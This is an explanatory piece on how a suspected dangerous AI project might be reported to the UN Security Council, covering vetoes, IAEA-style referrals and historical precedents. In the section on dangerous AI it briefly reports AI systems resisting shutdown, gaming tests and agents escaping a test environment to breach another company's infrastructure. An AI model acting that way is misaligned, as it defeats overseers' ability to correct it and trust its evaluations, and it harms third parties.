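# Reporting suspected attempts to build dangerous AI to the UN Security Council

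## What it would mean to report an AI project to the Security Council

The United Nations Security Council has primary responsibility within the UN for international peace and security. For decades it has received reports that states were secretly building nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Concern about AI is newer. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, told the Council that badly managed AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole", according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. If a government came to believe that another state, or a company on that state's territory, was secretly building AI that posed such a risk, the Council would be an obvious place to report it.

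No treaty forbids building dangerous AI, and no international body is responsible for reporting suspected attempts. Anyone who wanted to report one to the Security Council would have to use channels that states created for other purposes. Those channels differ considerably in who may use them and in what the Council receives.

### The Council and its votes

The Council has fifteen members, each with one vote. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States hold permanent seats. The General Assembly, which includes all UN members, elects the other ten for two-year terms. Under the United Nations Charter, the organisation's 1945 founding treaty, every member state agrees to carry out the Council's decisions. The Assembly can discuss peace and security and make recommendations, but it has no comparable power.

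A Council decision needs nine votes in favour. On matters of substance, such as sanctions or the use of force, any permanent member can also veto a decision by voting against it. A permanent member that dislikes a resolution but does not want to stop it can abstain, because the Council treats an abstention as consent. Because of the nine-vote rule, seven members can also defeat a resolution without a veto by withholding their votes.

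Procedural matters also need nine votes, but permanent members cannot veto them. Adding an item to the agenda and inviting someone to speak are both procedural. Members do contest these decisions. *The UN Security Council Handbook* (2019), by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, counts ten procedural votes between 2014 and 2018, seven of them over an agenda item. So a permanent member cannot keep an accusation off the agenda by its own vote, but it can veto sanctions or any other binding measure that might follow.

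By the end of March 2019, the Soviet Union and later Russia had cast 141 vetoes, the United States 85, the United Kingdom 32, France 18 and China 14. Neither France nor the United Kingdom had cast one since 1989. These figures understate the veto's influence because governments often drop a draft resolution when they expect a permanent member to block it. Diplomats call this the "hidden" veto, and it leaves little trace in the records.

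In most cases, a permanent member can veto action against itself. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from Council votes under Chapter VI, which covers peaceful settlement, but not from votes under Chapter VII, which lets the Council order sanctions or authorise force. Even under Chapter VI the rule has fallen out of use, and a member last abstained because of it in 1960.

The veto is a central difficulty for AI, because the largest projects are in countries that hold one. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the United States has 75% of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%. Companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models.

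### Complaint, referral and private warning

"Reporting" a suspected programme to the Council can loosely mean sending the Council any message about it. The message could be a government's complaint, an agency's referral or a private person's warning, which are very different things.

Any UN member may complain to the Council about a dispute, or a situation that might lead to one, even if it has no seat on the Council and no direct stake. It usually does this by letter, which the UN Secretary-General must pass to all Council members immediately. The complaint does not require a broken treaty or an inspector's finding, so it is quick and can already be used for AI. But the Council receives one government's word, quite possibly about a rival, and the evidence may come from intelligence that the government is unwilling to show in full.

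A referral is a formal report by a treaty body or agency whose own rules allow or require it to inform the Council. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material to check that states do not divert it to weapons. The IAEA Statute, the agency's founding treaty, lays down the steps:

1. Inspectors report any non-compliance, meaning a breach of obligations that the state has accepted, to the agency's Director General.
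2. The Director General passes the report to the Board of Governors, on which selected member states sit.
3. The Board calls on the state to remedy at once any non-compliance that it finds.
4. The Board reports the non-compliance to all IAEA members, to the Security Council and to the General Assembly.

The Board decides such questions by a simple majority of those present and voting, and no state has a veto there. A separate clause of the Statute requires the agency to notify the Council whenever its work raises questions within the Council's competence, even without a finding of non-compliance.

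A referral carries more weight than a complaint because it comes from an institution that the accused state has usually joined, and it rests on an obligation that the state accepted. But a referral is possible only once there is an obligation, inspectors with a right of entry, a body to vote on referrals, and a rule that names the Council as a recipient, and none of these exists for AI.

An engineer at an AI company, a scientist or a campaign group might write to the Council to warn it about a project. The Secretary-General must pass on communications from states and UN organs, as well as the Secretary-General's own, but has no duty to pass on private letters. An appendix to the Council's rules, which Security Council Report reprints, provides for a list of letters from private individuals and non-governmental bodies. UN staff circulate the list and give Council members a copy of any letter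 on request. The list includes only letters on matters already before the Council, so a warning about a project that no government had raised would probably not appear on it.

The Council can also invite people whom it considers competent to give it information. At the September 2026 meeting, which France convened, it heard Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel. But the Council chooses whom to hear, so an outsider cannot use this route to force a new subject on it. In practice, an outsider with a warning must first persuade either a government willing to complain or an agency with the power to inspect.

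None of the three obliges the Council to do anything about the project. Whether to act is a political decision of its members.

### What "dangerous AI" could mean

A report must also contain a specific allegation. "Dangerous AI" could mean a model trained beyond an agreed limit, a system its makers cannot control, or an attempt to build superintelligence, and each would require different evidence.

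A report that someone had breached an agreed limit would be the easiest to state and check. Developers create a modern AI model through a training run, a very large computation that sets the model's internal parameters. They measure the run's size in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty that would prohibit runs above 10^24 FLOP. Under such a limit, the accuser would be making a factual claim that a run had exceeded it.

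The size of a training run is only a rough guide to how dangerous the resulting model will be. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe size as "sometimes a proxy for risk", and Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities. Algorithms also improve, so the same amount of computation produces a more capable model each year. A limit that looked strict when states signed it could therefore become loose.

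Loss of control is closer to what many people fear, but it is much harder to prove. The United Nations panel found that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous AI systems are lacking. In laboratory tests, AI systems have violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Taken literally, "a system its makers cannot reliably control" might therefore describe many of the industry's most advanced systems, so a report on this ground would have to explain why one project was worse than the rest. Testing would not easily settle this, because leading systems are increasingly able to recognise tests and produce misleading results. Most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the strongest models.

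An accuser would probably have to rely on an insider or on an incident that had already happened. Clément Delangue, co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, described such an incident to the Council in September 2026, saying that OpenAI's AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision) had escaped their testing environment and breached his company's infrastructure.

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. A report of an attempt to build it would partly be an accusation about the developers' goal. That goal alone would not distinguish a secret project from others, because many AI laboratories openly say they want to build AI that surpasses people at every cognitive task. The accuser would also have to show how far the project had progressed, and states have not agreed on how to measure that.

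A project can also fit one of these meanings without fitting another. It might exceed a numerical limit yet produce a fairly ordinary model, or it might stay below the limit and, with better methods, produce one that escapes its makers' control.

No binding international agreement defines which AI projects count as dangerous. In September 2025 more than 200 public figures, including ten Nobel laureates, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree on binding limits by the end of 2026. Four months before that deadline, governments had not done so, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). On 24 November 2026 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still urging states to agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks, according to Xinhua's *UN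 chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The UN's scientific panel will not set a definition itself, because its mandate bars it from prescribing policy.

The missing definition matters less for a complaint than for a referral. The Council can invoke Chapter VII by finding a "threat to the peace", and its members have stretched that phrase over the years to cover terrorism, pandemics and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. They could stretch it to cover an AI project if they had the votes. A referral requires an agency to find a state in breach of an obligation, which it cannot do if nobody has written the obligation down.

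### What a large AI project consists of

Outsiders may be able to see much of what a large AI project requires, even though they cannot watch the model learn. Developers need thousands of specialised AI chips to train a leading model, and the chips are expensive. Scher and colleagues put the price of sixteen H100s, a widely used type from the American company Nvidia, at about $500,000 in 2025. At that rate, 5,000 of them would cost over $150 million, not counting the building or power. A small number of countries control critical inputs to the chip supply chain, so only a few parties handle large orders.

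The chips sit in data centres, which use a great deal of electricity and have fast connections that let the chips work together on one computation. According to Yeni Şafak's *UN chief warns AI is transforming warfare, urges action on autonomous weapons*, Guterres told the Council that AI's growing demand for energy, water, critical minerals and industrial capacity was already causing tension within and between countries. A project also needs specialist staff to design the training and keep the machines running, and they can disclose what they know. Scher and Thiergart think interviews and whistleblower programmes are likely to be effective and can be used to test claims about almost any part of a project.

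A government looking for a hidden project could therefore combine chip sales records, power consumption data, its own intelligence and insiders' accounts. Looking only for data centres would work poorly. Developers would probably carry out large runs at a few big sites if there were no restrictions, but a state that wanted to cheat on a ban might spread the work over many smaller ones, since improving techniques allow distant sites to act as one. For this reason, and because covert sites may be hard to find, Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips from the factory onwards.

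Even a complete count of the chips would leave a large doubt about their use. The same hardware can train a new model or run an existing one for its users, and Scher and Thiergart judge that using outside measurements such as power use to distinguish the two would be difficult against a well-resourced state. An observer might establish that someone had gathered the means for a very large training run, but investigators would need access to the site or help from someone inside to learn what the run was for and what it produced.

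As with AI, suspicions about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons are hard to prove because the ingredients also have peaceful uses. Governments and agencies have brought such suspicions to the Council many times, with very different results. These cases are the best available evidence of what must be in place for a report about AI to lead to investigation, and for investigation to lead to action. Plausible conditions include an agreed rule, a standing inspectorate, the accused state's willingness to admit inspectors, and the readiness of all five permanent members to let a resolution pass.

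## The Council's powers to hear, investigate and act, from 1945

Delegates signed the UN Charter in San Francisco on 26 June 1945, and its rules on bringing matters to the Security Council have barely changed since. The main change took effect in 1965, when the Council grew from eleven members to fifteen and the number of votes needed for a decision rose from seven to nine. The decisions from the 1940s and 1950s described below therefore needed seven votes.

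### Who can put a matter before the Council

Article 35 of the Charter gives any UN member the right to complain to the Council. A state outside the United Nations may raise only a dispute to which it is a party, and it must first accept the Charter's obligations of peaceful settlement for that dispute. This restriction rarely matters because nearly every state is now a member. Taiwan is the awkward case for AI, since its factories make most of the world's most advanced chips. It is not a UN member and few governments recognise it as a state, so in practice it would need a member to write to the Council on its behalf.

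Sending the Council a letter is much easier than getting it to meet. Formally, the Council's president must call a meeting whenever a state raises a dispute under Article 35, but most letters do not cite the article, and most letters about matters new to the Council lead to no meeting. According to the United Nations' *Consideration of the provisions of Chapter VI of the Charter*, part of an official survey of the Council's practice, only four letters cited Article 35 by name in 2021. Three of them concerned the dam that Ethiopia was filling on the Blue Nile. On 22 June Sudan asked for a session, Egypt backed the request three days later, and Ethiopia replied that the dam threatened nobody. The Council met on 8 July, under its existing agenda item on peace and security in Africa.

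The fourth letter came from Venezuela, which asked the Council to investigate mercenary operations that it said had been planned in the United States. No meeting followed. Unlike Venezuela, Sudan and Egypt could use an existing agenda item and were not accusing a permanent member. The cases also differed in other ways, and one year's letters are too few to show which difference mattered. The Council opened no new agenda item in response to a letter that year, so a government with a complaint about AI would probably do best to raise it under one of the Council's existing broad items.

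Under Article 11, the General Assembly may call the Council's attention to a situation likely to endanger peace, and it must refer any question that requires action to the Council. Article 12 bars the Assembly from making recommendations on a dispute while the Council is dealing with it, unless the Council asks for them. No state has a veto in the Assembly, so neither the United States nor China could block a referral on AI by itself. But a recommendation on peace and security needs two-thirds of the members voting, and that majority would be easier to get for a general warning than for an accusation against a named state. The Assembly referred nothing to the Council in 2021.

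Under Article 99, the Secretary-General may act on their own initiative to bring to the Council any matter that "in his opinion may threaten" international peace and security. This power is broader than Article 35 because it requires neither a dispute nor an accused state. A Secretary-General with credible evidence of a dangerous AI project could raise it without blaming a particular government. Article 100 forbids the Secretary-General to take instructions from any government.

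Dag Hammarskjöld invoked Article 99 on 13 July 1960, after the army of the newly independent Congo mutinied and Belgian troops intervened. The Council met that night. According to JURIST's *Article 99 of the UN Charter* (2024), the Council's resolution of 14 July authorised him to give the Congolese government military assistance until its own forces could do their job. Kurt Waldheim used the article in November 1979, after Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran. The Council unanimously called on Iran to release the hostages, but Iran held them for another thirteen months.

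Such appeals are rare. Just Security's *UN Secretary-General Invokes Article 99 in Letter to Security Council on Gaza* counts six explicit uses before 2023, the last in 1989. On 6 December 2023, during the war between Israel and Hamas, António Guterres wrote the next such letter, warning that public order in Gaza would soon break down completely and appealing for a humanitarian ceasefire (United Nations, 2023). Two days later the United States vetoed a draft resolution demanding one. Article 99 lets the Secretary-General bring a subject before the Council within hours, but gives him no control over how its members vote.

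Secretaries-General usually prefer to alert the Council without invoking Article 99. Guterres did this throughout 2021, when he drew its attention to worsening wars, the pandemic's effect on food supplies and the security consequences of climate change.

### Companies, scientists and whistleblowers

Private individuals and companies cannot place a warning on the UN Security Council's agenda. Its rules of procedure limit the provisional agenda to items that states, UN organs or the Secretary-General have communicated, and to unfinished or postponed business. At most, the Council may invite an engineer or a company to supply information under Rule 39.

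An early case from Czechoslovakia shows how an insider can bring an accusation to the Council. Communists took power in Prague in February 1948. Jan Papanek, the country's representative at the UN, broke with the new government, and on 10 March he wrote to the Secretary-General that the Soviet Union had brought the change about by threatening force. His letter did not itself put the matter before the Council. Two days later Chile, which had no seat on the Council, took up his accusation and asked for an investigation, and the Council added the question to its agenda. On 22 March it invited Papanek to take part, although a permanent member voted against inviting him. A whistleblower from an AI company would likewise need a government to adopt the accusation, and then nine Council members to ask for the testimony.

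Article 32 entitles an accused state that is a UN member and party to a dispute to join the Council's discussion, without a vote. An accused company could take part only if the Council chose to invite it, and would otherwise have to rely on its government to answer for it.

### The power to investigate

Under Article 34, the Council may investigate any dispute, or any situation that might lead to international friction, to determine whether it is likely to endanger peace. The Charter does not specify who should investigate, how they should gather evidence or whether they may enter a country without its consent. The Council partly answered these questions in its first fifteen years.

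On 3 December 1946 Greece complained to the Council that Albania, Bulgaria and Yugoslavia were supporting guerrillas across its northern border. In September the Soviet Union had vetoed an American proposal for a commission on the same border, but sixteen days after the Greek complaint the Council voted unanimously to create one. Resolution 15 (1946) gave each Council member a seat on the commission and required it to reach the area by 15 January 1947. The commission could work in all four countries and call on their governments, officials and citizens for information. The Soviet Union may have accepted it because it had its own representative on the commission and because the investigation covered Greece as well as its neighbours.

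The commission worked in Greece, Bulgaria and Yugoslavia, and within months a majority of its members found that Yugoslavia and, to a lesser extent, Albania and Bulgaria had supported the guerrillas. The Soviet Union vetoed three draft resolutions in July and August 1947, so the Council could not act on the findings. In September it blocked a request for the General Assembly to take over the case. The Council's majority then removed the item from the Council's list, a procedural step that could not be vetoed, and sent the papers to the Assembly. The Assembly took up the complaint and had the commission's report to work from.

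#### The double veto

In the Czechoslovak case of 1948, the accused state was the Soviet Union, a permanent member of the Council. It used what diplomats call the double veto, which rests on a statement that the United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and China made at the San Francisco conference of 1945. France later joined the statement.

The five accepted in this statement that no single member could prevent the Council from discussing a dispute. But they held that a decision to investigate could start "a chain of events" leading to enforcement, so permanent members had to be able to veto it. They added that if members disagreed over whether a matter was procedural, permanent members could also veto the decision on that question.

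The United Nations' *Article 27*, a chapter of the official digest of how UN organs have applied the Charter, records what happened on 24 May 1948:

1. The Council had before it a Chilean draft that would appoint a sub-committee to hear evidence and testimony. Supporters called this procedural, because Article 29 lets the Council create subsidiary bodies. Opponents called it an investigation, which a permanent member could veto.
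2. The president, who was the French delegate, asked the Council to decide first whether the vote on the draft should count as procedural. Eight members voted yes and two voted no, with one abstention. The Soviet Union was one of the two.
3. The president ruled that the Soviet vote had defeated the proposal to treat the draft as procedural, so the draft was open to veto.
4. Four elected members challenged his ruling. Under the Council's rules a president's ruling stands unless the Council overrules it, which took seven votes. Six members voted to overrule him, two voted to uphold him and three abstained.
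5. The Council voted on the draft itself. Nine members supported it and two opposed it, and the Soviet vote defeated it.

The Soviet Union used one veto to make the draft subject to veto and a second to block it. One more vote at the fourth step would have prevented this. The three members that abstained at that step were all permanent members, perhaps with their own future vetoes in mind.

The method failed in September 1950, when the delegate of Nationalist China, which then held the Chinese seat, tried to block an invitation to the People's Republic of China. The Council's British president ruled that the matter was procedural despite the delegate's vote. When the president put the delegate's objection to a vote, no member voted for it, voted against it or abstained, and the ruling stood.

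#### Laos, 1959

In September 1959 the government of Laos asked the UN for help against what it described as aggression from North Vietnam. Hammarskjöld asked for a Council meeting but, as Security Council Report notes, left members to decide whether to put the subject on their agenda. On 7 September the Council voted ten to one to add it.

France, the United Kingdom and the United States had prepared a draft that would appoint a sub-committee of Argentina, Italy, Japan and Tunisia to examine statements about Laos, receive more of them and "conduct such inquiries as it may determine necessary". American officials had based the wording on a 1946 resolution about Spain, whose sponsor had deliberately avoided proposing a formal investigation under Article 34. As in 1948, the Soviet Union asked for a preliminary vote on whether the draft was procedural, and lost it by ten to one. This time the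 Italian president ruled that the draft was procedural despite the Soviet vote, and three permanent members supported him. The Council adopted the draft that day, also by ten to one. According to the US State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting, the Soviet delegate called the resolution illegal and not binding.

The Soviet objection had some force. In the San Francisco statement, the five permanent members had said that an investigation might involve hearing witnesses, and calling a body a sub-committee does not make it procedural. The sub-committee seems to have recognized the problem. It described its work as an inquiry, meaning that it would receive information from the government concerned instead of seeking facts on its own initiative. But it also heard witnesses and, with the Laotian government's cooperation, visited the places where Laos reported attacks. Its November report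 did not clearly establish that regular North Vietnamese troops had crossed the border.

The cases of 1948 and 1959 are conflicting precedents, and the difference between them was more political than legal. In 1959 the other permanent members had agreed beforehand to get past the Soviet veto, and the Council's president was willing to rule in their favour. Nine equally determined members today could probably create a panel to collect statements about a suspected AI project in a permanent member's territory. The panel could hear former employees, chip suppliers and outside experts, but it could not force the accused government to open a data centre to inspection.

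### When an accused member must abstain

The Council's power to investigate falls under Chapter VI, where Article 27(3) requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting. On its face, this rule should stop a permanent member from vetoing an investigation of itself in a dispute to which it is a party. It has seldom had that effect, because the Council must first agree that the matter is a dispute and not merely a "situation", that the decision falls under Chapter VI, and that particular states are the parties. An accused member can contest each point.

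From the beginning, Council members avoided settling when the Charter required a party to a dispute to abstain from voting. When Syria and Lebanon complained in February 1946 about French and British troops on their soil, France and the United Kingdom denied that there was a dispute but offered not to vote. The Council accepted the offer without deciding whether a dispute existed. In February 1947 the United Kingdom accused Albania over mines that had damaged British warships in the Corfu Channel. The president held that appointing a sub-committee to examine the evidence did not fall under Chapter VI, where the abstention rule applies, so the British delegate voted on it.

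Egypt pressed the point hardest in 1951, when the Council was considering Egypt's restrictions on shipping bound for Israel through the Suez Canal. It argued that France, the Netherlands, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States had all made the same complaint, and so were parties to the dispute and had to abstain. With five of its eleven members abstaining, the Council could not have reached the seven votes it needed. The five replied that a political body will always include states with interests at stake and that Egypt's reading would paralyse the Council, and all five voted.

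Argentina was the last state to abstain under the rule, in June 1960, after it complained that Israel had abducted the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann from Argentine territory. The United Nations' *Article 27*, in its supplement for 1959 to 1966, records Argentina as present and not voting. Argentina held an elected seat, so it had no veto to give up. If states accused the United States or China over AI, the accused state could call the matter a general situation that concerned every country with an AI industry. Egypt's experience suggests that other members would let the accused state vote.

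### If investigators ask to enter

The Charter does not mention a right of entry for investigators. Under Article 25 members agree to carry out the Council's decisions, and under Article 2(5) they must give the UN every assistance in any action it takes. Together these duties suggest that a government must admit investigators the Council has decided to send. But Article 2(7) keeps the UN out of matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, and many governments have held that investigators need the host's consent. In the 1960s one delegation told a UN committee that the use of any fact-finding body should depend on voluntary acceptance.

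Under the resolution that created the Greek commission, the Secretary-General was to contact the four governments to make the commission's work easier, but the resolution set no penalty for refusal. Albania, Bulgaria and Yugoslavia dealt with the commission but refused to cooperate with the smaller group it left behind to keep watch.

The domestic jurisdiction rule does not bar enforcement measures under Chapter VII, and a state cannot legally refuse a binding order under that chapter to admit inspectors. The Council gave Iraq such an order in 1991, after Iraq's military defeat. A government could fairly claim that licensing its own AI companies was a domestic matter, and the Council would need a Chapter VII resolution to override that claim. A permanent member would veto such a resolution if it were aimed at itself.

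### National intelligence as evidence: October 1962

Without investigators on the ground, the Council depends on what governments choose to show it. Diplomats still treat the Cuban missile crisis as the model for presenting evidence to the Council. On 22 October 1962 President John F. Kennedy announced that American reconnaissance aircraft had found Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba, and the United States asked for an urgent Council meeting. On 25 October its ambassador, Adlai Stevenson, asked the Soviet ambassador, Valerian Zorin, whether his country was placing medium- and intermediate-range missiles there. Zorin, who was also the Council's president that month, replied that he was not in an American courtroom. Stevenson then took the Council through enlarged aerial photographs, site by site.

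Zorin suggested in 1962 that the photographs were forgeries, and he could cite a precedent. In April 1961 Stevenson had shown a UN committee a photograph of a bomber that he said defecting Cuban pilots had flown. The CIA had painted the aircraft to look Cuban without telling Stevenson. Stevenson responded to Zorin by challenging the Soviet Union to have Cuba let a UN team inspect the sites.

No team went, and the Council never voted on the draft resolutions before it. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, settled the crisis between themselves. Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to withdraw the missiles under UN inspection. Cuba refused to admit inspectors, so the United States counted the missiles from aircraft and ships as Soviet vessels carried them away.

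The photographs did much to persuade other governments and the public, though they could not change the Soviet vote. They were effective because a missile site is easy to recognise. Analysts could point to launchers, fuel trucks and missile trailers, and earlier pictures showed the same fields empty. A government accusing another of a secret AI project would have no such picture, because the accused country's data centre would look like any other from the air. To show what the computers were doing, the accuser would need intercepted messages, stolen files or a human source, and publishing that evidence could expose how it was obtained. A forgery charge would also be easier to make against a document than against the Cuba photographs.

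### From a finding to an order

Under Article 39, the Council can use its Chapter VII powers once it finds a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then make recommendations or take binding measures. The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, so members have been able to broaden the phrase's meaning.

The Council may then call for provisional measures under Article 40 to stop a situation getting worse, "without prejudice to the rights, claims, or position" of those concerned. Under Article 41 it may order measures short of force, such as cutting trade, transport, communications or diplomatic relations. If it considers those inadequate, it may use force under Article 42. The drafters expected states to place troops at the Council's disposal, but states never made the necessary agreements, so the Council authorises willing states to act instead.

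Article 40 would suit a disputed AI project well because the Council could call for a halt to a training run while it investigated, without first deciding that anyone had done wrong. Under Article 41, it could order states to stop supplying chips or to cut a site's network connections. Article 103 gives members' Charter obligations priority over those under other treaties, so a state could not use a trade agreement to justify continued sales. These measures bind states, not companies, and the government of the country where the developer worked would have to enforce them.

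The drafters of the UN Charter were thinking of armies in 1945, and the Council took decades to apply the phrase "threat to the peace" to much else. Its early record on weapons technology was poor. Article 26 makes the Council responsible for drawing up plans to regulate armaments, but in June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed an American draft resolution endorsing the UN Atomic Energy Commission's plans for international control of nuclear energy.

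The Council reached agreement more easily after the Cold War. On 31 January 1992, at its first meeting of heads of state and government, its president declared on behalf of all fifteen members that the spread of weapons of mass destruction "constitutes a threat to international peace and security". The members also undertook to work against the spread of technology for making such weapons, and to take appropriate measures when the IAEA notified them of violations. The statement covered a whole class of technology without naming an offender, and in principle the Council could say the same about certain kinds of AI. But such a statement is not a binding decision, and in 1992 the members could rely on treaties and inspectors that already existed. The Council did not make the idea binding law until 2004, when it adopted resolution 1540 on keeping these weapons from private groups.

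On 18 September 2014 the Council unanimously adopted resolution 2177, determining that the extent of the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was a threat to international peace and security, although nobody had built a weapon or intended harm. By this reasoning, a dangerous AI accident, or a system spreading beyond anyone's control, could also count as a threat even if no state had meant it to happen. The circumstances were unusually favourable to agreement, however. The governments of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone had asked for help, and the Council neither accused anyone nor invoked Chapter VII. It urged states to lift travel restrictions and send doctors and supplies, which no permanent member had much reason to veto.

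On 13 December 2021 Russia vetoed a draft resolution on climate change proposed by Ireland and Niger. The draft would have asked the Secretary-General to include climate-related security risks in the UN's work on preventing conflict. It contained no sanctions and would not have declared climate change itself a threat to the peace. Twelve members voted for it, India joined Russia in voting against, and China abstained. Russia and India argued that the subject belonged in the UN's climate negotiations, where every state takes part, and that bringing it before the Council would politicise it.

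For AI this is the most discouraging of the three precedents. States with large AI industries could make almost the same argument, that the subject belongs with the General Assembly and the UN's scientific panel. They could also object that finding an AI project to be a threat to the peace would be a legal step towards sanctions against a particular state. Russia and India could not make that objection about climate change, which is a diffuse process with many causes. Members who were happy to discuss AI in general might refuse to make such a finding.

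### After a veto

In June and July 1950 the Council authorised military help for South Korea while the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings. The Soviet delegate returned on 1 August and began using the veto again. The General Assembly responded on 3 November with resolution 377 A, known as Uniting for Peace. Under it, if disagreement among the permanent members prevents the Council from acting on an apparent threat to the peace, breach of the peace or act of aggression, the Assembly takes up the matter at once and may recommend collective measures. It can meet in emergency special session within 24 hours.

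The Council can call an emergency session of the General Assembly by a procedural vote, or a majority of UN members can request one. On 17 September 1960, after a veto of a resolution on the Congo, the Council called one by eight votes to two with one abstention. The Soviet Union objected that this required the permanent members' agreement, but the session went ahead. After the American veto of December 2023, the Assembly resumed an emergency session on Palestine that had opened in 1997. According to the legal journal JUSTICE, the Assembly adopted a resolution demanding an immediate humanitarian ceasefire, the release of all hostages and access for aid.

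Under the 1950 resolution, the Assembly may recommend force only in response to a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. An AI project still under construction would at most be a threat to the peace, so the Assembly could not recommend force against it. It could recommend that states stop selling chips or equipment to the project. The recommendation would not be binding, but the few countries that make such equipment could follow it without waiting for the Council.

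The newest mechanism is resolution 76/262, which Liechtenstein put forward and the Assembly adopted without a vote on 26 April 2022. Whenever a permanent member casts a veto, the president of the Assembly must convene a debate on the matter within ten working days, unless an emergency special session is already dealing with it. The Assembly invites the Council to send a report on the veto at least 72 hours before the debate, and the member that cast it may speak first. The debate cannot reverse the veto or oblige the member to attend, but it lets every other state question a government that has blocked action, which could matter for an AI project whose risks would fall on all of them. Only a veto that is cast triggers a debate, so a "hidden" veto, where the threat alone stops a draft on AI, would not.

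## Nuclear inspectors and Iraq, 1957–2003

Under the UN Charter, the Security Council learns of most threats from governments, which have their own reasons for reporting a threat or staying silent. The IAEA, whose Statute came into force in July 1957, gave the Council another source in inspectors who had been inside nuclear facilities. The agency made its first referral to the Council in 1991, over Iraq. In 2003, the United States presented its own intelligence about Iraq to the Council while inspectors were still working there, and most of its claims about Iraqi weapons were wrong.

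### The steps of a referral

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, which reports it to the Security Council. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* explains that this process is automatic in theory, because the Statute uses "shall" at each step. The General Conference, where all member states sit, approves most of the agency's reports to the United Nations, but the Statute exempts reports of non-compliance, so an accused state's allies cannot delay one there.

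Much depends on the Board, which must first decide whether there has been non-compliance, a term the Statute does not define. The General Conference elects 22 of the Board's 35 members, and the rest hold their seats because they are advanced in nuclear technology. In practice, these include all five permanent members of the Council, none of which has a veto on the Board. The Arms Control Association describes the Board as a political body that will not necessarily send every failure it hears about to the Council.

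The Statute's drafters expected the agency to supply nuclear materials and to check mainly the projects it had helped. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gave it a much larger job. States that joined without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and agreed to safeguards on all their nuclear material. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which diplomats usually call INFCIRC/153, is the model for these agreements. Two of its paragraphs deal with a state under suspicion.

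Under paragraph 18, the Board can call on a state to act without delay, for example by opening a building, if the Board decides the action is "essential and urgent" for verification. It can do so even if the state has begun a formal dispute. Under paragraph 19, the Board can report a state to the Council if the agency cannot confirm that all the state's nuclear material has stayed out of weapons. The Board must first consider how much assurance the inspections have provided and give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. The state cannot take the Board's finding to arbitration.

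The Board does not have to prove that anyone built a bomb. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, draws on an American record of the negotiations to argue that the drafters intended this because they doubted that inspectors could ever prove diversion. He thinks a state's refusal to cooperate can be enough for a finding, but that the Board cannot treat ignorance as guilt. Where the purpose of some material is unknown, he holds, the evidence must make diversion more likely than not. An AI agreement would need a clause like paragraph 19 even more than the nuclear treaty did, since inspectors who reached a data centre after a training run might find only ordinary computers.

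The Board has used its discretion unevenly. Between 1991 and 2011 it found six states in non-compliance: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Romania's case was an experiment with plutonium under the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, which the new government itself disclosed. South Korea in 2004 and Egypt in 2005 had also failed to declare nuclear material or activities. The Board judged these breaches very serious but did not find either state in non-compliance. Carlson points to poor training and weak regulators in both countries, which made an innocent explanation believable. South Korea was also an American ally, and the procedure leaves room for that to influence the Board. The Board referred another case, Iran's, to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, as Gauquelin and Zappei (2026) reported in *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*.

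Under Article III.B.4, the agency notifies the Council even without a finding of non-compliance, which can avoid the argument over what that term covers. Such a notification is easier to agree on but gives the Council less to act on.

### Auditing what states declared

Inspectors can report only what they find, and until 1991 they looked almost entirely at material that states had declared. The model agreement works like a financial audit. The state keeps an account of its nuclear material, and inspectors compare the records with the reports, measure the material, and use seals and surveillance equipment to check that nobody has moved it between visits. A 1989 IAEA paper described the goals of inspection as mainly accountancy, to confirm that a facility's records were correct.

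The agreement also restricts inspections. On routine visits, inspectors may go only to "strategic points" that the agency and the state have agreed on beforehand. They normally give 24 hours' or a week's notice, depending on the material, although the agency can make some visits unannounced. A facility with little nuclear material receives at most one routine inspection a year. The state can object to individual inspectors, in which case the agency must propose others.

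States with civil nuclear industries did not want inspectors to slow down their plants or take commercial secrets, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's model safeguards agreement requires the agency to avoid both. Governments with large AI industries would probably ask for similar limits.

The agreement covers all of a state's nuclear material, declared or not, and allows "special inspections" at other locations if the state's information is inadequate. But the agency needs the state's consent to visit those locations, and any disagreement goes to the Board. Before 1991 the agency had used special inspections only at installations that states had declared. To request one elsewhere, it would have needed to know where to look, and it had no satellites or spies of its own.

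### The strike of June 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a research reactor that France was building for Iraq at the Tuwaitha nuclear centre near Baghdad. Israel said Iraq meant to use the reactor to make plutonium for bombs. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections, but Israel had not joined the treaty and did not accept inspections of its own main nuclear site.

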